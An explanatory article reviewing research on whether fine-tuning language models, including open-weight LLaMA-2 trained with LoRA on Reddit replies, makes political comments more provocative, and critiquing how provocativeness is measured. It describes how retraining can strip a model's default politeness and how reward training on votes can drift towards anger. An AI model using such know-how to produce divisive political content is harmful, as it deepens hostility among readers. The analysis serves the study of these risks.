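# Persuasive and polarising text from language models, and whether fine-tuning makes it more provocative

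## What fine-tuning changes, and how persuasion differs from provocation

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people also use them for political writing, such as campaign messages, social media replies and comments on news stories. Such text can change readers' minds, but it can also anger them or deepen the dislike between political camps. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of texts or rewards, which changes how it writes. Researchers have begun to test whether fine-tuning makes political comments more provocative.

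Researchers were worried about political misuse of language models before ChatGPT was released. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a survey by the AI company DeepMind, warned that people could use the models to write content that "fuels polarisation campaigns". It labelled the risk "anticipated" rather than "observed", although it cited a demonstration that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could imitate the writing of violent extremists. A year later, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark covering 30 models, included tests of "narrative wedging", which means writing messages that divide people by group identity.

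### From predicting text to answering politely

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, developers run trillions of tokens through the model. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. Barolo (2026) gives an example in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers. After the words "The study found that", a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

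This procedure produces a base model, which continues any passage in the style of its training text. Most of that text comes from the web, including abusive text, and nothing in the procedure favours politeness. A base model does not reliably answer questions either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how two models continued the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

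Instruction tuning is the further training that produces this second kind of behaviour. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) established the usual method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests, and trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same request, and the team used the rankings to train the model to give the kind of answer people preferred. In Lambert's account, training on example answers mostly teaches a model format, while training on preferences shapes its style and tone. The courteous tone that users now expect comes largely from the preference stage.

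Whether InstructGPT is less toxic than GPT-3 depends on the request. When Ouyang and colleagues told both models to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when they asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Developers have since trained their models to refuse many such requests, but the 2022 result shows that a model that follows instructions well can also follow an instruction to be toxic.

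### Prompting, supervised fine-tuning, LoRA and reward models

Prompting does not change a model's weights. Each prediction depends on the preceding text, so an instruction, a persona description or a few sample comments (a "few-shot" prompt) will shift the probabilities of everything that follows. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, distinguishes prompting from instruction tuning, which does change the weights. Without the prompt, the model returns to its default tone.

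Supervised fine-tuning does change the weights. It uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, on a much smaller set of examples that somebody has picked for a purpose. If x is a prompt and y the example reply, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training looks for weights that maximise the sum, over all the examples, of

log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which is the log-probability of each token in the reply, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose the examples are angry comments from a political forum. Training then makes comments like them more probable, and the change persists whether or not the user's next prompt asks for anger. But nothing in the formula singles out provocation. Spelling, length, slang, favourite topics and hostility all count in the same way, so a model can come to resemble a forum closely while picking up only part of its temper.

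Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a great deal of computer memory. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, avoids most of that cost. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, start from the fact that a model stores its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. They freeze each original matrix W₀ and add a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA.

Here B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one, and training changes only these two. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size found in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, whereas B and A together hold about 98,000 if B has four columns and A has four rows. B starts out filled with zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes B. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The correction took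 up 35 megabytes, and a user can swap one correction for another without changing the main model.

Fine-tuning took far less computation than pretraining even before such savings. Ouyang and colleagues used 4.9 petaflop/s-days on supervised fine-tuning of their largest model and 60 on the preference stage, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Lambert notes that a few thousand examples can be enough to change a model substantially. For political text, these low requirements matter most with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can watch for abuse and cut off a customer. Once the weights are public, the developer loses that control, and other people can train away the model's default politeness.

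Reward models bring in a different training signal. A reward model reads a reply and returns a single number, a prediction of how well the reply will do on some goal. To build one, developers usually collect pairs of replies with a record of which did better. They then fit the scores r so that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means odds of about seven to one. The language model then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The same method can train for goals other than helpfulness. Barolo mentions Reddit upvotes as one source of preference data, and a record of which messages changed readers' minds could also be used.

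Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples, so hostile examples are the most direct route to hostile text. Training on examples with no hostility in them can also weaken a model's polite default. Training against a reward gives the model no set texts to copy, but if the reward is based on votes and angry comments collect more of them, the model can drift towards anger although nobody chose or asked for angry examples. Lambert describes the general problem as over-optimisation: the score only approximates what the developers want, so hard training raises it in ways they did not intend.

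### Four effects of a political text

People often call a political comment "effective" or "divisive" without saying what it did to its readers. Four effects need separate names.

- **Persuasion** is a change in readers' views. Researchers usually estimate it as the difference in average opinion between people who read the text and a control group who did not.
- **Ideological polarisation** is movement of people's stated political positions further apart.
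- **Affective polarisation** is growth of dislike between political camps, whatever their positions on issues. According to *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025), most scholars understand it as the distance between liking for one's own party and dislike of the other.
- **Provocation** is the arousal of anger, indignation or hostile replies. Its commercial form has a name, ragebait, which Oxford University Press, in *Oxford Word of the Year 2025 is "rage bait"*, defines as content "deliberately designed to elicit anger or outrage", typically to win traffic or engagement.

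Text can provoke readers without persuading or polarising them. In an invented example, a town council proposes to charge £2 an hour for parking on the high street, and someone writes under the local paper's story: "If two pounds is too much for you, the high street won't miss you." Forty people reply, most of them furious. The comment contains no reason for or against the charge, so nobody changes their mind about it. Supporters of the charge find the comment as rude as opponents do, and both put it down to one unpleasant stranger, so neither side thinks worse of the other.

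Figures from a made-up survey show what each effect would look like alone. The survey covers equal numbers of residents near the high street and drivers from the villages. Each person rates, from 0 to 100, their support for the charge and their warmth towards the other group.

| Result after reading | Residents' support | Drivers' support | Warmth towards other group | Angry replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
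| No effect | 70 | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| Provocation only | 70 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Persuasion only | 75 | 35 | 50 | 0 |
| Ideological polarisation only | 75 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| Affective polarisation only | 70 | 30 | 40 | 0 |

In the row for ideological polarisation, residents' support rose by five points and drivers' fell by five, so average support stayed at 50. A study that reported only the average would show no persuasive effect, even though many people changed their minds in opposite directions.

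Changes in attitudes and in feelings towards the other group rarely occur alone, but experiments can separate them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), seeing a member of the opposing group agree lowered affective polarisation by 4.8 points, while the gap in attitudes hardly changed (0.7 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero). Seeing a member of one's own group disagree reduced both. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that ideological polarisation rose while affective polarisation fell.

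Scholars disagree about how ideological and affective polarisation relate. According to the review *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025), some regard them as largely distinct in the United States, while others hold that disagreement over policy drives dislike of political opponents. The review also cites surveys from 53 countries in which high affective polarisation went together with democratic backsliding, the erosion of democratic institutions, while high ideological polarisation did not. This correlation does not show which causes which, but it is reason enough not to use a measure of one kind of polarisation as a substitute for the other. Counting angry replies does not measure either kind.

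### More provocative than what?

The claim that fine-tuning makes a model "more provocative" is incomplete until someone names the comparison. Three are in use.

To see what fine-tuning changes, researchers give a model the same request before and after training and compare the responses. The change depends heavily on the starting model. An instruction-tuned model begins polite, so fine-tuning it on ordinary forum comments may make it more provocative simply by bringing back the forum's normal tone. A base model has less politeness to lose. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, found a similar difference when they had nine open-weight models imitate replies from X, Bluesky and Reddit. Fine-tuning helped the instruction-tuned models most to pass as human, but made some of the base models easier to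 detect. The study measured how recognisable the replies were, not how provocative they were, though toxicity was among the features that most consistently distinguished them from human replies.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original model given a suitable prompt tests whether fine-tuning adds anything to what a user could get by typing a request. If a prompt works as well, restricting fine-tuning would prevent little. But the result depends on the prompt. Liang and colleagues found that changing the details of a few-shot prompt could move one model's accuracy on one task from 30% to 80%. A finding that fine-tuning beats prompting therefore holds only for the prompts the researchers tried, and a more skilful prompt might reverse it.

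When testing whether machine-written comments would make a forum angrier than its members already do, the choice of people to compare the model with matters as much as the choice of prompt. A model trained on a forum's most hostile threads may write more provocatively than the average member but less provocatively than the people who wrote those threads. A model that is only as provocative as the people it imitates could still change a forum by writing far more than they do.

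The three comparisons can give different results for the same set of comments. For example, raters might score provocativeness from 1 to 5 and give the untuned model 2.0, the fine-tuned model 3.2, the human commenters 3.5 and the untuned model with a well-chosen prompt 3.8. The fine-tuned model would then be much more provocative than the untuned model, slightly less provocative than people, and clearly less provocative than the untuned model with the prompt. In a real experiment with Reddit-style political comments, reported in *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (2025), raters found the untuned model with a prompt the most provocative and the fine-tuned model with a prompt the most credible.

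## How provocativeness is measured

The raters in that Reddit experiment scored each reply from 1 to 5. Other studies of political text use software instead of raters, or record how readers responded. These methods measure different things, so a model can score as more provocative on one and less on another.

### Ratings by people

The simplest method is to ask people to rate how provocative a comment is, then average the ratings for each model. *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* uses a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (highly provocative), but it words the question in two ways, as how "engaging or polarizing" a reply was and as how "engaging or provocative" it was. A warm, funny reply can be engaging without angering anyone, so a high average may partly reflect liveliness.

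Even a better question would leave a lot to the rater's judgment. Some people report their own irritation, while others guess how the members of a forum would feel. Raters also differ in how readily they give a four, which some reserve for open abuse. An average of 3.5 may therefore mean different things in different studies, and comparisons are safest when the same people rate all the texts. Ratings are also slow and expensive to collect, so researchers with millions of comments use software instead.

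### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier is a program that learns from comments people have labelled and then scores new ones. The best known is Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It scores short texts from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on 31 December 2026.

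Researchers often reduce the scores to the share of texts above a threshold:

toxic share = (number of texts scoring above 0.6) / (number of texts).

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) used this threshold for replies that models wrote while imitating real users of X. The choice of threshold can change which model appears more toxic. Suppose all of model A's comments score 0.55, while 90% of model B's score 0.10 and the other 10% score 0.65. At a threshold of 0.6, none of A's comments count as toxic and 10% of B's do. At 0.5, all of A's comments count as toxic, while B's share is still 10%.

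An average toxicity score needs no threshold, but it doesn't show how much the comments vary. Churina and Jaidka (2024), in *Incivility and Rigidity*, report an average toxicity of 0.18 for one fine-tuned model, with a standard deviation of 0.20. They also used Perspective's scores for narrower qualities, including "inflammatory remarks", which is closer to provocation than toxicity is.

Nudo and colleagues added a measure that allows for how rude the imitated person already was. They took 30 of the user's earlier posts and calculated the percentile rank of the model's reply, whose toxicity score is t:

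P(t) = (number of the 30 posts scoring t or less) / 30.

If 27 of the posts score no higher than the reply, its rank is 0.9. If the model's replies were about as provocative as its users' posts, the ranks would be spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. Ranks clustered near 1 mean that the model exaggerates how provocative its users are.

Perspective's definition of toxicity fits provocation badly because it ties toxicity to people leaving a discussion, while a provocative comment often makes them stay and argue. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critique based on 241 papers that use or study the tool, cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there. The same post can drive one reader away and draw another in, so a single score for the text can't describe both reactions.

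Hartmann and colleagues also list technical faults in Perspective, which scores each text without the surrounding conversation and reads only the first 501 characters. The score doesn't measure severity or the share of people who would object. Jigsaw also sometimes retrained the model without announcing it. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way. If a study scored one model's comments in 2021 and another's in 2023, such an update could have looked like a difference between the models.

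Perspective is particularly unreliable on political text. On tweets by members of the US Congress, it reached an F1 of at most 0.33 against human judgements of incivility at any threshold. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that were uncivil with the share of uncivil texts that the tool flagged, and a perfect tool scores 1. Perspective's scores also depend on language. It gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

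Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects much of Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, it tends to score profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Researchers can also write their own definition. Motte studied tweets by members of Congress from 2017 to 2022 using both Perspective and a language model with a custom definition of political incivility, which excluded respectful criticism.

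### Hostility from word vectors, slant from phrases

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* measures hostility by how close a comment's vocabulary lies to the word "hate". A program called word2vec first gives each word a vector, a list of numbers, based on the words that tend to appear around it. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar vectors. The researchers average the vectors of all the words in a comment to get a vector c, and compare it with h, the vector for "hate":

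hostility = (c · h) / (|c| |h|).

This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A comment can score high without containing "hate", because words such as "racist" and "intolerance" have vectors close to that of "hate". Ordinary comments score well above 0, with an average of 0.504 on Reddit's largest political forum. The method classified 74% of comments correctly when checked against expert ratings.

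Averaging over words ignores their order, so "Drivers hate residents, not cyclists" and "Drivers hate cyclists, not residents" get identical scores. A plea to stop hating people may score as high as an attack, and one vicious phrase in a long, calm comment barely changes the average.

The same study measures partisan slant from the phrases that Democrats and Republicans use in Congress. Each phrase gets a weight according to which party used it more in the 2021 Congressional Record. "Gun violence" counts towards the liberal side and "gas prices" towards the conservative side. In simplified form, a comment's raw score is the sum

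w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …,

where w is a phrase's weight and f is how often it occurs in the comment. The researchers then rescale the results to run from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). They compared this measure with seven classifiers built on language models, and found positive but modest correlations with all of them.

The method goes back to *What Drives Media Slant?*, in which Gentzkow and Shapiro used it to compare newspapers. They noted that the index ranks newspapers against one another and cannot show how far any of them is from unbiased reporting. A more basic limit for measuring provocation is that the index depends on party vocabulary, so a polite speech on fuel costs can score as strongly partisan, and an insult with no party vocabulary scores zero. Someone who quotes an opponent's phrase to mock it gets a score on the opponent's side.

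### Language models as judges

A language model can also do the rating. Researchers give it a text and a rubric, which explains what each score means, and it returns a label or a number. They have used this method to detect populism, which sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. In *Populism Meets AI*, Jung, Chatterlev and colleagues (2025) gave several models an adapted version of the training that human coders had received, including example speeches for points on the scale. The models scored leaders' speeches about as accurately as expert coders did. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) treat populist rhetoric as one possible side effect of training a model to win votes. Populism overlaps with provocation but is not the same thing, since a very populist campaign speech can please nearly everyone who hears it.

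A model judge's reliability depends on the task. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three model judges and three people rated the political lean of 100 responses from −3 to +3. The judges' average scores had a correlation of 0.626 with the human averages, which means they accounted for about 39% of the variation in them. That is enough to detect an overall trend, but an individual score could be far from the human rating.

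A judge's scores can also follow human ratings closely and still be consistently too high or too low. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared two model judges with its author's scores for 145 answers about abortion, on a scale from 0 to 10. The judges' average was within one point of the author's score for 78% of the answers, but it was 0.54 points lower overall because the rubric gave one common kind of answer a lower score than the author had. Such an offset matters little if it is the same for every model compared. It would distort the result if the judge marked one model's style down more than others', or if researchers compared judges' scores for a model with people's scores for human comments.

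### Readers' own reactions

Ratings and classifiers predict how readers will react. Researchers can also observe reactions directly, first through behaviour such as how long people stay, whether they share a post and how many reply. Hartmann and colleagues cite research on Twitter in which toxic conversations had larger and deeper reply trees than others. They also cite work in which hostility towards the opposing political side was the strongest predictor of sharing on Facebook and Twitter. But these behaviours can have causes other than provocation. A famous author gets more replies than an unknown one, and people share posts they admire as well as posts that enrage them.

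A feeling thermometer is a survey question that asks people how warmly they feel towards a group, from 0 for very cold to 100 for very warm. Subtracting one answer from another gives a figure for affective polarisation:

warmth towards own party − warmth towards the other party.

If a reader rates their own side 80 and the other side 30, the gap is 50. If reading a comment lowers the second rating to 25, the gap grows to 55. The gap does not measure anger at a single commenter, and it can shrink only because readers feel less warmly towards their own side.

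The text of replies gives more information about anger. Software can estimate the emotions expressed in replies, so researchers can study provocation across millions of posts, but this method misses people who get angry and don't reply.

### Ragebait on Japanese X

*From Detection to Characterization* (Qi, Ito and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Tokyo, is the largest attempt so far to detect provocation directly. It defines ragebait by the poster's apparent intention to anger readers and by the reaction the post is likely to get. The goal was a detector that could apply this definition to Japanese posts on X.

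Toxicity scores would have missed much of the ragebait, because it often relies on irony or selective framing. In the invented town council example, "Three new benches, and we only had to lose the library. Bravo." contains no rude word. It is provocative only if the reader knows that people loved the library, which the text doesn't mention. Selective framing can work without any hostile tone: "The council spent £40,000 on flowers in the week it closed the day centre" may be true word for word, and infuriating only because the writer left out that a bequest paid for the flowers. A classifier trained on rude wording has nothing to detect in either example. In the Tokyo study, all the judges labelled as ragebait a real post remarking that people who say they are neither left nor right nearly always turn out to be right-wing. They agreed that a long grumble about an expensive cooker was not ragebait,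 despite its negative tone.

Qi and colleagues started from a 1% sample of Japanese-language activity on X between October 2022 and June 2023, about 154 million records. For training, they kept about 5.8 million posts that had drawn some attention and labelled a selection of them in two stages. First, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini judged 20,000 random posts and labelled 822 (4.11%) as ragebait. That was too few to train a good detector, so the team built a rough one and used it to pick 30,000 likely candidates with high engagement. GPT-5.4 mini labelled 8,747 of these as ragebait. After removing duplicates and adding an equal number of other posts, the team had 18,558 posts, 16,558 for training and 2,000 for testing.

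They trained six small Japanese language models on these labels and combined the best three by vote. The result matched the label on 84% of the test posts. This figure measures how well the detector reproduces GPT-5.4 mini's labels. Two crowdworkers labelled 200 of the posts without seeing those labels, and each agreed with them about 75% of the time.

The team then ran the detector on 17.4 million posts and flagged 6.42% as ragebait. If the true rate were 4.11%, as in GPT's random sample, more than a third of the flagged posts would be false alarms. This is only a rough check, because the two sets of posts were selected differently. Party politics, personal conflict, vaccines and disease, and gender and discrimination together made up 52% of the flagged posts' content, compared with 15% for other posts.

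Ragebait also spread faster, mainly through replies and quotes. Qi and colleagues measured how many reposts, likes, replies and quotes each post gained per hour, adjusted for the author's number of followers. Replies and quotes grew clearly faster for ragebait, and the gap lasted for days. Reposts grew only slightly faster, and likes grew at about the same rate.

The responses were angrier too:

| Emotion detected | Replies to ragebait | Replies to other posts | Quotes of ragebait | Quotes of other posts |
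|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 26.6% | 4.3% | 35.5% | 6.4% |
| Disgust | 57.2% | 19.4% | 69.5% | 21.2% |
| Joy | 48.6% | 81.6% | 43.1% | 82.7% |

One reply can count under several emotions. The software detected joy in almost half the replies to ragebait, so either supporters were cheering or it detects joy too readily. The contrast between the columns is more reliable than any single percentage.

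A sixfold difference in anger is strong evidence that the detector finds posts that provoke people, but weaker evidence that the writing caused the anger. The comparison does not hold the subject constant, and posts about vaccines or party politics may attract angry replies whatever their wording. The second stage of labelling also favoured posts with high engagement, and it supplied most of the ragebait examples but only about half of the pool of other posts. The detector may therefore have learned some features of popular posts as well as provocative ones.

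### What a kappa of 0.57 allows

The two crowdworkers agreed with each other on 78.5% of the 200 posts. Two people tossing coins would agree on about half, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. GPT had labelled half of the 200 posts as ragebait. If each worker also said yes half the time, both would say yes by chance on 25% of posts and both no on another 25%, so pₑ is 0.5 and

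κ = (0.785 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.57.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The workers' kappa with each other was 0.57, which Qi and colleagues call moderate. GPT's kappa with each worker was about 0.50, so it agreed with them nearly as much as they agreed with each other.

Kappa also depends on how common the label is. If two raters each call 4% of posts ragebait, they will agree by chance on 92%, mostly because both say no. Agreement on 95% of posts then gives a kappa of only 0.35. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, kappas were low on the topic of Nazism because nearly every answer took a position, which made chance agreement high.

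Disagreement on this scale makes small differences between models hard to establish. If the two workers disagreed only because each made random mistakes, equally often in both directions, 78.5% agreement would mean that each mislabels about 12% of posts. If one model writes ragebait 50% of the time and another 55%, the gap measured by a rater with that error rate would be about 3.8 points instead of 5. With 100 comments from each model, the margin of error on that gap is about 14 points either way. Reducing the margin to the size of the gap would take about 1,350 comments from each model, compared with about 770 if the labels were perfect.

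Five-point ratings have the same problem. If they have a standard deviation of 1.2 and each of two models gets 50 independent ratings, the margin of error on the difference between the models' averages is about 0.47, so a lead of 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

Rating more comments averages out random mistakes, but it does not correct for a rater who is consistently stricter or who dislikes one model's style. Large differences between models are therefore much easier to trust than small ones. To show that one model is slightly more provocative than another, a study needs the same raters for both, raters who don't know which model wrote each comment, and far more comments than most small studies collect.

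### BLEU and perplexity

Papers on fine-tuned models often report two further numbers beside provocativeness, and neither measures it. BLEU, which researchers designed for machine translation, counts how many words and short phrases a reply shares with a reference text:

BLEU = BP × exp[¼ (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄)].

Here p₁ is the share of the reply's single words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on. BP is a penalty for replies that are too short. In a study of forum comments, the reference is usually what a real user wrote, such as "You people never learn." Three of the four words in the friendly reply "You people learn fast" occur in that reference. "Typical. Did nobody read the report?" shares no words with it, although its tone is much closer.

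Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model:

PPL = exp[−(1/N) Σ log P(wᵢ)],

where N is the number of tokens and P(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to each token, in light of those before it. A perplexity of 30 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. A stock insult is highly predictable and an original compliment is not, so low perplexity can go with either tone. Researchers do not even agree on what a low value indicates. *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* takes it as a sign of fluency, and the study of Reddit's political forum takes it as a sign that a machine wrote the comment.

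Fine-tuning on forum replies should improve both numbers, because it trains the model to predict such replies. The fine-tuned model in *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* did best on both, but not on provocativeness.

### The measures compared

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating, 1 to 5 | How provocative a text seems to the raters | Reactions of the actual audience; small differences, unless the sample is large |
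| Toxicity score, 0 to 1 | Rude or abusive wording | Irony, selective framing, context |
| Share of texts above 0.6 | How often wording is clearly rude | Everything just below the threshold |
| Similarity to "hate" | Hostile vocabulary | Word order, negation, who is attacking whom |
| Slant from congressional phrases | Which party's language a text resembles | Tone; partisan views in other words |
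| Language-model judge | Whatever its rubric describes, including populism | Accuracy on single texts; consistency when the prompt or model changes |
| Ragebait detector | Apparent intent to anger and the likely reaction | Cases where GPT and people disagree |
| Emotions in replies | Anger among people who responded | Silent readers; whether the topic or the wording caused it |
| Feeling thermometer | Warmth or dislike towards political groups | Anger at a single commenter |
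| Shares, replies, time spent | Attention | Whether readers were angry or pleased |
| BLEU | Word overlap with a reference reply | Tone and meaning |
| Perplexity | Predictability to a language model | Tone and meaning |

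## The Reddit experiment with a fine-tuned LLaMA-2 model

*Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (Pazzaglia et al., June 2025) is the most direct test so far of whether fine-tuning makes political comments more provocative. The researchers fine-tuned a small chat model on Reddit arguments, then asked people to rate its replies alongside replies written by humans.

### Four versions of one chat model

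Pazzaglia and colleagues collected political comments, each paired with a reply, from sixteen of Reddit's thousands of forums, called subreddits. In training, the comment served as the prompt and the reply as the text to reproduce, so the model learned how people on these forums answer one another, whether joking, explaining or insulting.

The team used LoRA to fine-tune LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, an open-weight model with about seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023. The "Chat" version is instruction-tuned, so the model was already polite before the experiment.

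They then compared the original and fine-tuned models, each with and without a prompt describing the kind of reply they wanted. This design can separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of the prompt, and can show whether a prompt works differently on the fine-tuned model.

The team used 48 comments for testing. For the human ratings, 16 people read ten comments with five replies each, one from each version of the model and one from a real Reddit user. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 for credibility and for provocativeness. If everyone rated every reply, there were 800 ratings on each scale, or 160 for each source of replies.

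### The ratings and the abstract

The fine-tuned model with the prompt had the highest average score for credibility, at 3.87, slightly above the real replies at 3.71. The original model with the prompt had the highest average for provocativeness, at 4.03. The text of the paper does not give the other averages.

According to the abstract, models trained on partisan data can write "highly plausible and provocative comments, often indistinguishable from those written by humans". The credibility scores support "plausible", but raters found the model more provocative without the training. Someone who read only the abstract would probably think the training had made the model more provocative.

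To test whether replies are "indistinguishable" from human ones, researchers can use a Turing test, in which judges try to say which text came from a machine and the model passes if they do little better than guessing. Credibility scores don't measure how well judges can tell the two apart. Two sets of replies could both average 3.8 even if judges picked out the machine most of the time, perhaps because it ended every reply with a question. Texts that fool people can also differ in ways that software can detect. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025) prompted GPT-4 to write Reddit comments about the 2016 US election. The researchers could not tell these from real comments by reading them, but the two groups were well separated when a program mapped them by meaning.

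Here are the results for the three comparisons set out earlier. The comparison of the model before and after training takes two rows, one with the prompt and one without:

| Comparison | Result for provocativeness |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model against the original, both with the prompt | The original scored higher |
| Fine-tuned model against the original, both without the prompt | The text gives no averages |
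| Fine-tuned model against prompting alone | Prompting alone scored higher |
| Fine-tuned model against real Reddit users | The text gives no averages |

The missing averages matter most for the comparison without a prompt, where fine-tuning could have made the model much more provocative and still left its score below 4.03. The experiment therefore does not rule out an effect of fine-tuning on provocativeness, though it does show that this prompt could get a high score from this model without fine-tuning.

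### What the prompt asked for

The prompt asked for "engaging, thought-provoking" replies, and raters scored engagement and provocation on a single scale. A model could therefore score highly by following the prompt well, without making anyone angry.

In the invented dispute over parking charges, one reply might be "Would you still support the charge if your village had one bus a day?" Another might be "Then park in a field, like your grandparents did." A rater could reasonably give both a 4, the first for being engaging and the second for being rude, so an average of 4.03 could come from either kind of reply.

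This overlap probably helped the original model more than the fine-tuned one. Meta had trained LLaMA-2 Chat to follow users' instructions, and fine-tuning it on Reddit replies, which people write without instructions, may have made it follow them less closely. It would then have written fewer of the engaging replies the prompt requested and more of the ordinary remarks people expect on Reddit. That would explain why it scored lower on one scale and higher on the other, though Pazzaglia and colleagues did not test this.

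"Thought-provoking" is also usually a compliment, and a prompt that asked for something else could have produced a different ranking.

### How much ten comments can show

Pazzaglia and colleagues report no significance test, so the paper leaves open whether the credibility gap of 0.16 points could be due to chance. A rough calculation suggests that it could. Suppose that the average score for a reply varies from one comment to the next with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The standard error of the difference between two sources of replies, each with ten replies, is then

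0.5 × √(2/10) ≈ 0.22.

This is the typical size of the gap that would appear by chance if the two sources were equally credible in general. The observed gap is smaller, and its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.3 to +0.6, so real replies could be more credible. The spread of 0.5 is an assumption for illustration, and a smaller spread would narrow this range.

Having 16 raters does not remove the problem. If one of the fine-tuned model's ten replies happens to be very funny, all 16 people may score it highly, but they are reacting to the same lucky reply. Extra raters give a better estimate of how good those ten replies were, but little information about how good the next ten would be.

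All the sources replied to the same ten comments, so comparing them comment by comment could reduce the error somewhat if certain comments bring out better replies from every source. If the scores of two sources had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall to about 0.16, the same size as the gap. Without this pairing, a study would need about 150 comments to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.16.

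By the same arithmetic, with ten comments and a spread of 0.5, the original model would have to lead by about 0.44 points on provocativeness for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The text does not include the size of its lead.

Even a clear lead would show only how the replies seemed to 16 raters, because the experiment did not measure whether readers became angry, wrote hostile answers, changed their minds or thought worse of the other side.

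### Checking the training record

According to the paper, LoRA trained 39,976,960 weights, a number that can be checked from the model's dimensions. Documentation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and the software to run them, lists the standard sizes for a model of this type as 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and an inner width of 11,008. Each layer contains seven large matrices. Four, which the model uses to relate tokens to one another, measure 4,096 by 4,096. The other three measure 4,096 by 11,008, or the reverse.

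For a matrix with m rows and n columns, LoRA adds r(m + n) trainable numbers, where r is the rank, the number of columns in B and rows in A. With a rank of 16, the count is:

- four square matrices: 4 × 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 524,288
- three larger matrices: 3 × 16 × (4,096 + 11,008) = 724,992
- one layer: 524,288 + 724,992 = 1,249,280
- 32 layers: 32 × 1,249,280 = 39,976,960

The paper's figure therefore exactly matches the number of weights LoRA trains at rank 16 on all seven matrices. The paper's total of 43.54 billion weights cannot be right for a model with seven billion. It also contradicts the paper's statement that the trained weights made up 1.13% of the total, since 39,976,960 is only 0.09% of 43.54 billion.

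The paper's number of trainable weights is 1.13% of 3.54 billion, so the most likely explanation is that a misprint put an extra 4 at the front of the percentage. This is an inference, but a published tutorial supports it. Adkins (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Llama 2 with QLoRA*, loaded the same chat model in a compressed form that uses four bits for most weights. The software counted 3,508,801,536 weights in total, including 8,388,608 trainable ones. Replacing Adkins's trainable weights with the number in the paper gives a total of 3,540,389,888, of which 1.13% are trainable.

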